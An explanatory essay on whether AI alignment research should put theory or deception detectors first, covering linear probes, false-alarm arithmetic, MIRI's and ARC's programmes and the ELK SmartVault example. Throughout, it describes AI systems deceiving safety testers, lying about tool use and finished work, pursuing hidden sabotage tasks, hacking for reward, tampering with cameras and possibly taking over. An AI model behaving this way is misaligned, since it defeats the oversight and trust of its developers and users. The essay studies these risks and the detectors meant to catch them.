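# Theory First or Detectors First in AI Alignment Research

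## What is the dispute about, and how can progress be judged?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some researchers work on detectors, which use a model's outputs, or the numbers it computes internally, to flag a kind of behaviour such as lying. These researchers disagree about the order of work. The theory-first view is that they should have a definition, an argument or a mathematical account before they build a detector, or at least before they trust one. The detector-first view is that they should build and test detectors immediately and use the results to refine their concepts.

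Suppose a team wants to build a detector that flags when a language model deceives the people it works for. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) describes the sequence of events that such a detector should interrupt. A model develops aims its developer did not intend, passes the developer's safety tests by deceiving the testers, and does harm after release. If the detector worked during the tests, the developer could find the fault, retrain the model and test it again.

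The team could gather several thousand transcripts in which a model lies and as many in which it is honest, train a classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new ones. Or it could first ask what deception is inside a network, since a classifier trained on mislabeled transcripts will learn the wrong thing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raised this concern in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built detectors anyway in *Telling FIBS*. They set aside what they called the "philosophical uncertainty" around deception and trained on the narrower category of statements that the model believes to be false.

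Even they had to define what counts as a model believing something, though, and they listed three kinds of evidence that would be enough. So hardly anyone in this dispute proposes to build without thinking first. The disagreement is about how much a team must settle beforehand, and what sort of thing.

### Three meanings of "theory"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "theory", which researchers use for at least three different things.

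One is a conceptual definition. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A lie, as most detector papers use the word, is a statement the model itself believes to be false, whatever its purpose. A model that misleads a user with carefully chosen true statements deceives without lying, and a detector of the kind Hollinsworth and colleagues built isn't designed to catch this. A model that says something it believes to be false because the user asked it to play a liar is lying by this definition, but may not be trying to mislead anyone. Which transcripts a team labels deceptive therefore depends on the definition it picks.

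Another is a mathematical account. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works mostly on theory, wants a formal notion of "explanation". Given a network's weights and a set of inputs, this notion would specify what it means to explain why the outputs show a certain pattern, and how to compute whether the same explanation covers a new case. Paul Christiano wrote in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) that the group did not yet have an adequate notion, and gave his reasons for looking for one.

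The last is an understanding of mechanism, or knowing how a particular trained network arrives at its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to get it by taking networks apart, as an engineer might work out an unfamiliar circuit. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and now judged its work by results on concrete tasks.

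These are separate achievements. A perfect definition of lying would not show researchers where in a network to look for it. Even with a complete wiring diagram, people might still disagree about whether some part of the network counts as a "belief". Evidence about one kind of theory also may not apply to another. For example, Google DeepMind's disappointment with reverse-engineering is some evidence about the study of mechanisms, but very little about whether ARC's mathematics will work out.

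### The three lines of research

Researchers have argued over this in three areas. The oldest is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show and "knows" that someone has tampered with them, though the footage looks fine. When ARC announced the report, it described the difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

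Deception probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations to flag lies or deceit. The detector-first view has had most of its following in this area, which also has the most quantitative results.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) grew out of ELK. A MAD system should flag cases where a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar internal reason, such as when the model predicts that a diamond will appear on camera because a thief has left a fake. In principle, the system needs only examples of normal behaviour. Some researchers have pursued MAD through mathematics, while others have built anomaly detectors without waiting for the mathematics.

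### How a linear probe works

The linear probe is the simplest detector, and researchers compare most others against it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio and describe how to build one.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations; in a large model the list runs to thousands. Call the list *h*. To train a probe, a team collects examples and labels each one 1 (lie) or 0 (honest). It runs every example through the model and records *h* at a chosen layer, either for one token or averaged over many. Then it fits a list of weights *w*, as long as *h*, and a single number *b*, so that

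score = w·h + b

comes out high on the lies and low on the honest statements. The product w·h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. During training only *w* and *b* change. The language model stays as it was, and since it computes its activations anyway, running the probe costs next to nothing. Last, the team picks a threshold, and the alarm sounds when the squeezed score exceeds it.

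In a toy model with three activations, training has produced a detector with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. On one statement the activations are (1.5, 0.2, 0.4), so the score is 3.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2.0. On another they are (0.3, 0.8, 0.6), so the score is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.9. The sigmoid converts these scores to 0.88 and 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the first statement.

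The probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, but nothing in this procedure specifies that this direction must represent deception. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a probe measures a given feature when its learned direction lines up with that feature's own direction. If all the lies in the training set come from role-play, a probe can score perfectly by detecting role-play. A theory-first researcher will see this as a reason to get the concept right beforehand, while a detector-first researcher will see a reason to collect more varied examples and test on strange ones.

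### What AUROC leaves out

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (some papers write AUC), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Say the team tries its toy probe on three new lies, which score 0.88, 0.70 and 0.40, and four honest statements, which score 0.60, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.10. The lie scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, all except 0.40 against 0.60, so the AUROC is 11/12, about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.0.

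That calculation uses no threshold, but an alarm needs one. At a threshold of 0.5, the toy probe catches two lies out of three (its recall) and wrongly flags one honest statement in four (its false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate). Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can perform quite differently once a threshold is set. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors on AI agents that pursued a hidden side task alongside their assigned work. On one suite of tests, their best AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. They then set each detector to flag 1% of innocent steps. On the agent where the gap was widest, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

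Why 1%, or lower? Because deception is probably rare, and when the thing one is looking for is rare, false alarms swamp the true ones. The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, follows from a formula that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) states as

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

where π is the base rate, the fraction of all cases that are truly positive. Suppose a detector with 90% recall watches a million replies:

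| Base rate of deception | False alarm rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

The first three rows describe the same detector with the same AUROC. When 1 reply in 10,000 is a lie, someone who investigates its alarms will look into about 111 innocent replies for every lie. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for defences against faked audio and video, and adds that how much precision is needed depends on what an alarm triggers. Halting a customer's work unnecessarily does more harm than rereading a transcript unnecessarily.

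One in 10,000 is a realistic figure for some behaviours. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an automated grader to measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Per 100,000 replies, they counted about 8 in which the model falsely claimed to be working in the background, 207 in which it lied about its use of tools, and 259 in which it misrepresented how much work it had finished. The detector in the table's first three rows would be right in about 16% of its alarms for lies about tools, and in fewer than 1% for false claims of background work. The plots that worry alignment researchers most may well be rarer than either of these behaviours.

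False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because agents act many times in a row. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps, and the errors are independent, a blameless run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. In practice errors bunch together, so the number of runs the alarm would stop can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports this bunching in a probe meant to detect when agents are about to leak information. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, 24% of the calls that this probe flagged were real leaks.

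A second check is an obvious remedy, but it does not always help. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and a full language model for the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, and the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, requiring a low-compute text check to agree with the probe brought no detectable improvement, because the text check missed most of the leaks at strict thresholds.

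### Four tests of progress

Therefore, neither a high AUROC on familiar data nor an elegant definition can settle which order of work is better. Four kinds of result are better evidence, and an outsider can check for each.

A concept or problem statement counts as progress if other people have built an experiment, a dataset or a method around it. Citations alone are weak evidence. The paper by Smith and colleagues arguably meets this standard, because Hollinsworth and colleagues say they tried to avoid many of the problems it raised by training on falsehoods told knowingly.

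A method counts as progress if someone has measured its performance on cases unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, a much milder change than the step from today's staged lies to a capable model's real ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, can score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

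Negative results also count if they redirected work. The same team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate and, ideally, meaningful features. The team predicted that probes built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. They mostly did not, and the team cut back that research.

Finally, progress can be judged by whether a method is used in practice. Google has put probes into the public versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because these probes monitor what users ask for, their deployment does not establish whether a probe can catch the model itself lying.

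Two of these tests, performance on unfamiliar data and practical use, favour people who build things. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to this way of thinking, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The objection has some force, and a theory that passes none of the tests by December 2026 may just be slow. But Christiano, whose own programme was as theoretical as any in the field, also wanted outside checks. In 2022 he wrote in ARC's post that interpretability benefits from "downstream" tasks that show whether researchers are making progress, and he proposed several, starting with detecting backdoors that an attacker has planted in a model.

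## Why did some researchers want theory first, and what was the reply?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, made the earliest sustained case for doing theory first. It turned to full-time technical research in 2013, years before language models were capable enough for researchers to usefully probe them for lies. Its early agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, argued that developers would need theoretical knowledge to design agents that behave as intended in situations their programmers did not foresee. MIRI's staff therefore worked mostly on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. For instance, they asked how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove.

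### Deconfusion and the Moon rocket

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called the aim of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant getting to the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old, or a first-rate mathematician in 1700, would get confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. An undergraduate today can avoid this confusion because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts that anyone can now learn.

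His argument for doing this before advanced AI arrives runs roughly as follows:

1. Smarter-than-human AI will bring enormous optimising force to bear on real problems, and the greater the force, the more precisely people must aim it.
2. Today's concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" are too muddled for that. Soares's evidence was that he couldn't explain them himself without taking care not to talk nonsense.
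3. Developers can build such an AI without clearing up the muddle. Evolution produced human brains with no model of what it was doing, and humans now use birth control.
4. So researchers need to clear up the muddle beforehand, or developers may end up with a system whose internal goals are very different from the ones they trained it for.

Even if all of this is right, mathematics about ideal agents may not be the way to clear up the confusion, because experiments can clarify concepts too. Soares accepted this, and by 2018 MIRI was also writing software to test its intuitions. But he admitted that one had to judge the results mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

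Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the same case as a story. His dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. Beth and her colleagues at her institute worry that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there. They are trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso thinks this is useless because nobody is going to fire real spaceplanes out of cannons. He asks why they can't aim at the Moon, take off and let the pilot steer.

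Beth replies that anyone who could really plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She also thinks precision lets people catch each other's mistakes. When she tells someone with a vague design why their rocket might miss the Moon, they can always answer that it won't do that. She is trying to raise the odds of success above zero, rather than from 99% to 100%.

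This analogy illustrates MIRI's view very well, but as an argument it assumes what is in dispute, because Yudkowsky chose a problem that we know people couldn't have solved without the missing theory. Alfonso's pilot does roughly what detector-first researchers propose, which is to watch for signs of trouble, correct course and carry on. Whether this works for AI depends on whether the signs appear in time.

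### How outsiders judged the work

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI's research, based on five recent results that MIRI submitted as particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, and eight outside academics shared the reviewing. They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also doubted that MIRI's problems were crucial, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

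MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. That may well be true, and if so, the review is weaker evidence against MIRI than it looks. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic of them. But if a dozen qualified readers can't tell whether a research group has made progress, the group has lost one of the main ways to discover that it has gone wrong.

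In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, gave a 10% chance that this research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. His main reason for doubt was that he couldn't find a single case where researchers had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that it inspired their work, but inspiration is a much weaker kind of usefulness. He also expected that, if a lack of basic understanding did cause trouble, some informative failures would occur early, in systems too weak to do great harm.

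Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can make the eventual system very hard to align. He compared them to programmers' decision in the early 1970s to have the C language mark the end of a text string with a special character instead of storing the string's length. Software still has security holes because of that decision. This is a good example of a harmful early mistake, though programmers learned how harmful it was only after years of using C.

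MIRI's work on logical induction then partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A highly regarded machine learning researcher reviewed the work very positively, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) cites that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research as a whole, but now thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

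### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI had already begun to change course in 2017, when it started a more engineering-heavy programme. Part of the work was a search for an alternative to training by gradient descent, built on new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start. Its staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematicians, and kept the results private by default. In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the people behind the new work expected to abandon it soon.

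Two years later they had given up on it as their main effort. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), senior staff had grown more pessimistic after further work on it. MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for new approaches, but apparently none convinced the leadership. By 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its top focus, and MIRI (2024) described scaled-back ambitions for alignment research and new staff for governance and communications.

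The failure of MIRI's programme in 2020 is ambiguous evidence against the theory-first view. The programme that failed was the one with the software experiments. MIRI continued some of its older mathematical work, and two of its researchers' theoretical frameworks came out that same year. Because MIRI published so little about the failed programme, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were wrong or only needed more time.

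The episode does support a narrower criticism, that theoretical research goes off course without feedback. The people closest to the research were confident in 2018 and had lost most of their hope by the end of 2020. No outside group could have warned them, because none could see the work. By the tests of progress set out earlier, the private programme produced nothing that others could build on, while logical induction, which MIRI published, at least won over a sceptical expert.

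### Rockets, steam engines and thermometers

Both Soares and Yudkowsky leaned on the history of science, so it is worth checking what that history was.

With rockets, the theory did come first. In the late 17th century, Isaac Newton described how a cannonball could orbit the Earth, and nobody put a satellite into orbit until 1957. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, another essay that uses the rocket analogy, draws the modest lesson that hitting a chosen spot on the Moon may require theory that leaving Earth does not.

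But Newton could explain orbits that Johannes Kepler had already worked out from Tycho Brahe's long series of observations, whereas MIRI in 2013 had no advanced AI to observe. Newton's theory also wasn't enough for a landing. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* dates the real development of astrodynamics, the science of spacecraft trajectories, to the 1930s, and adds that a Moon landing required solutions to many other problems at least as difficult. NASA had all the orbital mechanics it needed, but its first six Ranger missions still failed before the seventh sent back close-up pictures of the Moon in 1964.

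With steam engines the order was reversed. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines only in 1824, in an attempt to understand machines that already worked. The theory then gave engineers something they hadn't got from tinkering, namely a ceiling. In its modern form, the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work is

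maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K), this gives 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. No amount of better metalwork will beat it.

This is the best precedent for building first, but the failures engineers faced were obvious. Boilers blew up and killed people throughout the 19th century, whereas testers who are deceived by a model think the test went well.

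The history of the thermometer is a closer match to the dispute about detectors. As the philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), early thermometer makers faced a circular problem. To read a temperature off a column of mercury, they had to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter, but to find that out they needed a thermometer that already worked. People who build probes to detect lies have much the same problem, since they can't check a probe without knowing when the model is lying.

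Physicists got out of the circle gradually. They started from the bodily sense of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and came to trust the instruments more. They adopted the boiling point of water as a fixed point, then discovered that it varied with the pressure and even with the vessel. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He varied the construction of one type of thermometer and checked whether the readings still agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's theory to define absolute temperature from 1848 onwards, and by then physicists had decent instruments to connect the definition to.

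So the concept and the instrument improved together over about two centuries. Soares's own example of successful deconfusion is similar. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by experiment and filled hundreds of pages with notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later compressed his findings into a few equations. Soares stressed how quickly the field moved once it had the equations, but Maxwell would have had little to formalise without Faraday's work.

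On balance, these cases favour starting to build detectors early, with one reservation. Measuring a gas doesn't change how gases expand, but training a model until a probe stops flagging it may change how the model represents a lie. Any agreement developers found among their probes before that training would no longer be good evidence.

### Christiano's worst-case method

Christiano had another reason for working on paper, which was that experiments on today's models might not settle what future ones will do. In *My research methodology* (2021) he was concerned with AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction, which he called egregious misalignment. His reasoning was this:

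1. Whether most methods for preventing it succeed depends on detailed facts about neural networks, such as what they learn and how this changes as they grow.
2. It should be possible to avoid so extreme a failure however those facts turn out.
3. Thinking up one way for a method to fail is often quicker than finding out how the method behaves in practice.
4. So it is worth searching on paper for a training method, competitive with ordinary ones, for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. Once such a method exists, people should build it and see.

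He illustrated the search with a chain of proposals. Developers could train an AI to find plans whose predicted results look good to humans on video. But the AI might find a plan that tampers with the cameras to show false footage of a good outcome. Developers could give the human judges AI assistants to point out what they have missed, but the AI's model of the world might be too complex to split into pieces that the assistants can handle. So perhaps developers should search directly for a model of the world that humans can understand and that predicts the data just as well. In response to this proposal, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and never needs any human concept.

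That last story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. The relief was temporary. A less extreme version, in which the AI's concepts are merely alien to humans, caused the same difficulty. (ARC later wrote up its work on latent knowledge as a contest of this kind between a builder and a breaker.)

Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives all such stories. He thought failure would also be informative, since it would probably expose simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable. But he also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. So he wanted theory and applied work to go on in parallel, and he expected the applied work to cost orders of magnitude more.

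Yudkowsky disputed the optimism in this argument. He thought that optimising hard for almost anything would produce egregious misalignment by default, and that nobody could yet describe a method for avoiding it in enough detail for an ordinary engineer to start coding. Christiano softened his wording but kept his intuition. He said that if he wrote code that began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would think somebody had made an avoidable mistake.

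Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but doubted that he could use it himself. Developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a model learns, so a researcher can always say that some circumstance the developers never considered might set off a disaster. Shah asked what stops a researcher from giving that answer every time. Christiano replied that he keeps adding detail until the story either contradicts something he knows or seems sound, and he agreed that deciding when to stop takes judgement.

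The worry about drift applies to Christiano here as well. An algorithm designer looking for a worst case can write down a particular graph, with every vertex and edge, and anyone can check that the algorithm runs slowly on it. A story about the world is never that complete. Christiano acknowledged the difference and offered cryptography as an encouraging precedent. Its founders began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. But they had definite ciphers to attack, while Christiano's breaker attacks proposals that often exist only as sketches.

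### The case for iteration

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out nearly the opposite plan. They thought a solution that keeps working at any level of capability was probably very difficult to find, so they proposed instead to align the best systems they had, learn from what went wrong, and eventually hand over most alignment research to AI. They believed they could probably get that far without fundamentally new ideas.

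Their example was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger. Some customers also found it much less creative than the original models. The team hadn't realised this, and it seems unlikely that anyone could have worked it out from theory alone.

Anthropic, which also develops frontier models, took a broadly similar position in 2023. *Core Views on AI Safety* warned that rapid progress might continue until AI exceeded human abilities across a broad range, and that AI might speed up its own development. If so, theory has little time to mature. In a shorter announcement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it wanted research to cover everything from worlds where safety is easy to worlds where it is extremely difficult. A sympathetic reader paraphrased the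 outlook as the view that nobody knows how to make real progress without empirical iteration, so researchers have to make iteration work somehow.

The reply is strong against MIRI, because its members had no reliable way to learn which of their questions mattered. Even Beth, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, concedes that this is hard to know in advance. But the reply relies on future systems resembling current ones, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged when they listed their plan's limitations. They wrote that a major discontinuity could make most lessons from models like InstructGPT useless, and that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

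### Why Christiano went back to theory in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained why he was choosing an ambitious theoretical project when so much other work was urgent. He put a 20–30% chance on existing alignment and control methods breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. When developers penalise bad behaviour, they may get a model that behaves well, or one that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. He thought the evidence of the last few years had only made the second outcome look more likely.

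Christiano praised current research but thought that much of it could fail at the same time. If models learn to game training however developers set it up, no adjustment to the training will help. If models also become able to take over in ways that humans can't recognise, monitoring will stop working too. Detection, meanwhile, leaves open what to do next. The FAR.AI team planned to catch a deceptive model in testing, retrain it and test it again. Christiano fears that retraining may eventually fail to fix the fault, and that developers who know this will still find it hard to wait for long.

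Dewey had expected weaker systems to fail in ways researchers could learn from, and in a sense they did. Christiano gave the example of a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, in order to get reward. But he doubted that such incidents would inspire a fix. He argued that nothing conceptually surprising has to happen between that model and one that would try to take over the US government, and that the later model would just be smarter.

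Christiano may be right, but his claim is narrow. He agreed that observed failures help developers improve the methods they already have, but doubted that failures suggest fundamentally new ones. InstructGPT fits this claim, since customers' complaints gave OpenAI problems to fix but didn't change the basic method. The thermometer fits less well, because the disagreements Regnault measured changed physicists' view of which instruments to trust.

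ARC's plan is to find explanations for why a network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict what it will do in new situations, and then use the predictions to define a better training objective. At present, nobody can work out from GPT-5.6's internals how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems, so they have to run it and count. Christiano described the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considered very likely and which most mathematicians and physicists believe in some form. The second is that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network to produce the behaviour, and he gave this less than even odds.

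He saw about a 10% chance that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits as well, he estimated that the next few years of its work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considered an exceptionally large reduction for one organisation. He also said that if the bet fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. That partly answers the charge of drift, as do results that outsiders can check, such as ARC's algorithm for estimating a simple network's average output more efficiently than by sampling.

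Christiano was mostly proud of a 2016 essay in which he had tried to picture what transformative AI would look like, but he thought he had focused too much on inventing methods and had underrated scientific understanding. He now believed that scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" going to fundamentally new methods. The best-known advocate of theoretical alignment research therefore now wanted theory to be a well-staffed backup plan instead of coming before everything else.

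### Does AI that proves theorems make theory cheaper?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If AI can do this, perhaps the old complaint that theory is too slow no longer holds.

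AI should make alignment theory much faster where theorists have precise conjectures, as ARC now has about estimating the outputs of networks. It helps less where researchers are still looking for the right concept. Since Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, mathematicians have known exactly what a proof would have to establish. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a network to deceive or to know something.

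The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a related distinction in a 2025 essay about automating alignment research. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. Some resembles ordinary science, where experts argue about what a result means but can run another experiment. In conceptual research, people mostly think and argue, with no outside result to show who was right. Carlsmith considered humanity's record of evaluating such work fairly weak, and he pointed to how long disagreements in philosophy and politics last. He counted formalising alignment concepts as conceptual research. Proofs are easier to evaluate because formal methods give people a way to check them.

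OpenAI's plan depended on the belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Carlsmith considers this plausible for experiments and proofs but doubtful for concepts. An AI could quickly produce dozens of definitions of deception, each with correct theorems attached, but someone would still have to decide whether any of them captured what people are afraid of. This problem is familiar in cryptography. In the discussion of his 2021 essay, Christiano said that for almost any practical system with a security proof, he would expect to be able to describe possible attacks that the proof doesn't rule out.

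Still, making proofs easier to produce may help with concepts indirectly. Researchers often abandon a definition when somebody derives an absurd consequence from it, and AI can search for such consequences continuously. Readers of a computer-checked proof also don't need to trust whoever wrote it, as long as they make sure that it proves the right statement. This matters if the writer is an AI that might be sabotaging the research. Carlsmith also suggested that AI could first automate the experimental side of alignment, and researchers could then use those experiments to test ways of judging conceptual work.

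ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI assistance, and Christiano was hiring someone to automate as much of their work as possible. But he thought AI's conceptual research might remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, even as AI sped up nearly everything else. If existing methods break down, people may have only months or years to find new ones, amid a good deal of chaos, so he preferred to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

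## What did the eliciting latent knowledge report establish by argument alone?

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Christiano wrote in December 2021 with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Mark Xu of ARC, is probably the clearest example of theory-first work in alignment. It contains no experiments. The three researchers go through a series of methods for training a model to report what it knows, and for each they describe a situation in which the trained model would still give a false answer.

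### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a predictor, a network that takes recent camera footage and a possible plan of action and predicts what the camera would show next. People judge samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted footage this model scores highest.

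A plan that keeps the diamond safe produces good footage, but so does one that replaces it with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. Christiano and his co-authors thought installing more cameras was sensible but did not want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera, and the owner would be in an arms race with the vault's own security system.

The predictor, however, must in some sense have the missing information. If it correctly predicts that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, something in its computation must reflect the hack. So the owner would like to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject every plan that involves tampering, even without understanding how the tampering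 works.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to train it on situations so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. To see how this could fail, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The two nets have different variables. The human's might include one for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

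Training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the points where the predictor locates the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a human who saw them would believe.

Suppose the training set has four clips, each paired with the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and the loss is the share of answers that differ from the human's label.

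| What happens in the clip | Truth | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crumpled photo of the diamond over the lens | No | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps in an excellent glass copy between two frames | No | Yes (mistaken) | No | Yes |

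On the first three clips both reporters have a loss of 0. A million more clips like these would leave them tied. With the fourth clip included, the direct translator's loss rises to 1/4, because it contradicts a wrong label, while the human simulator's stays at 0. Once the SmartVault is in use and fakes the footage in a way no person could detect, the direct translator will answer no and the human simulator yes. An owner who relies on the human simulator will then be rewarding the AI for tampering again.

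*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a version of the same problem in a chatbot. A model that calculates what people are likely to believe will answer yes if someone asks whether it is now completely honest. If asked for a superintelligent insight, it will answer that all problems are the fault of the questioner's outgroup.

This part of the argument is simple logic and doesn't depend on Bayes nets. If a network could learn either reporter, and both give the same answers on the training set, they have the same training loss. Which one training would produce then depends on the inductive bias of the training procedure, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and his co-authors wrote only that the outcome wasn't obvious, and that this was enough to worry them.

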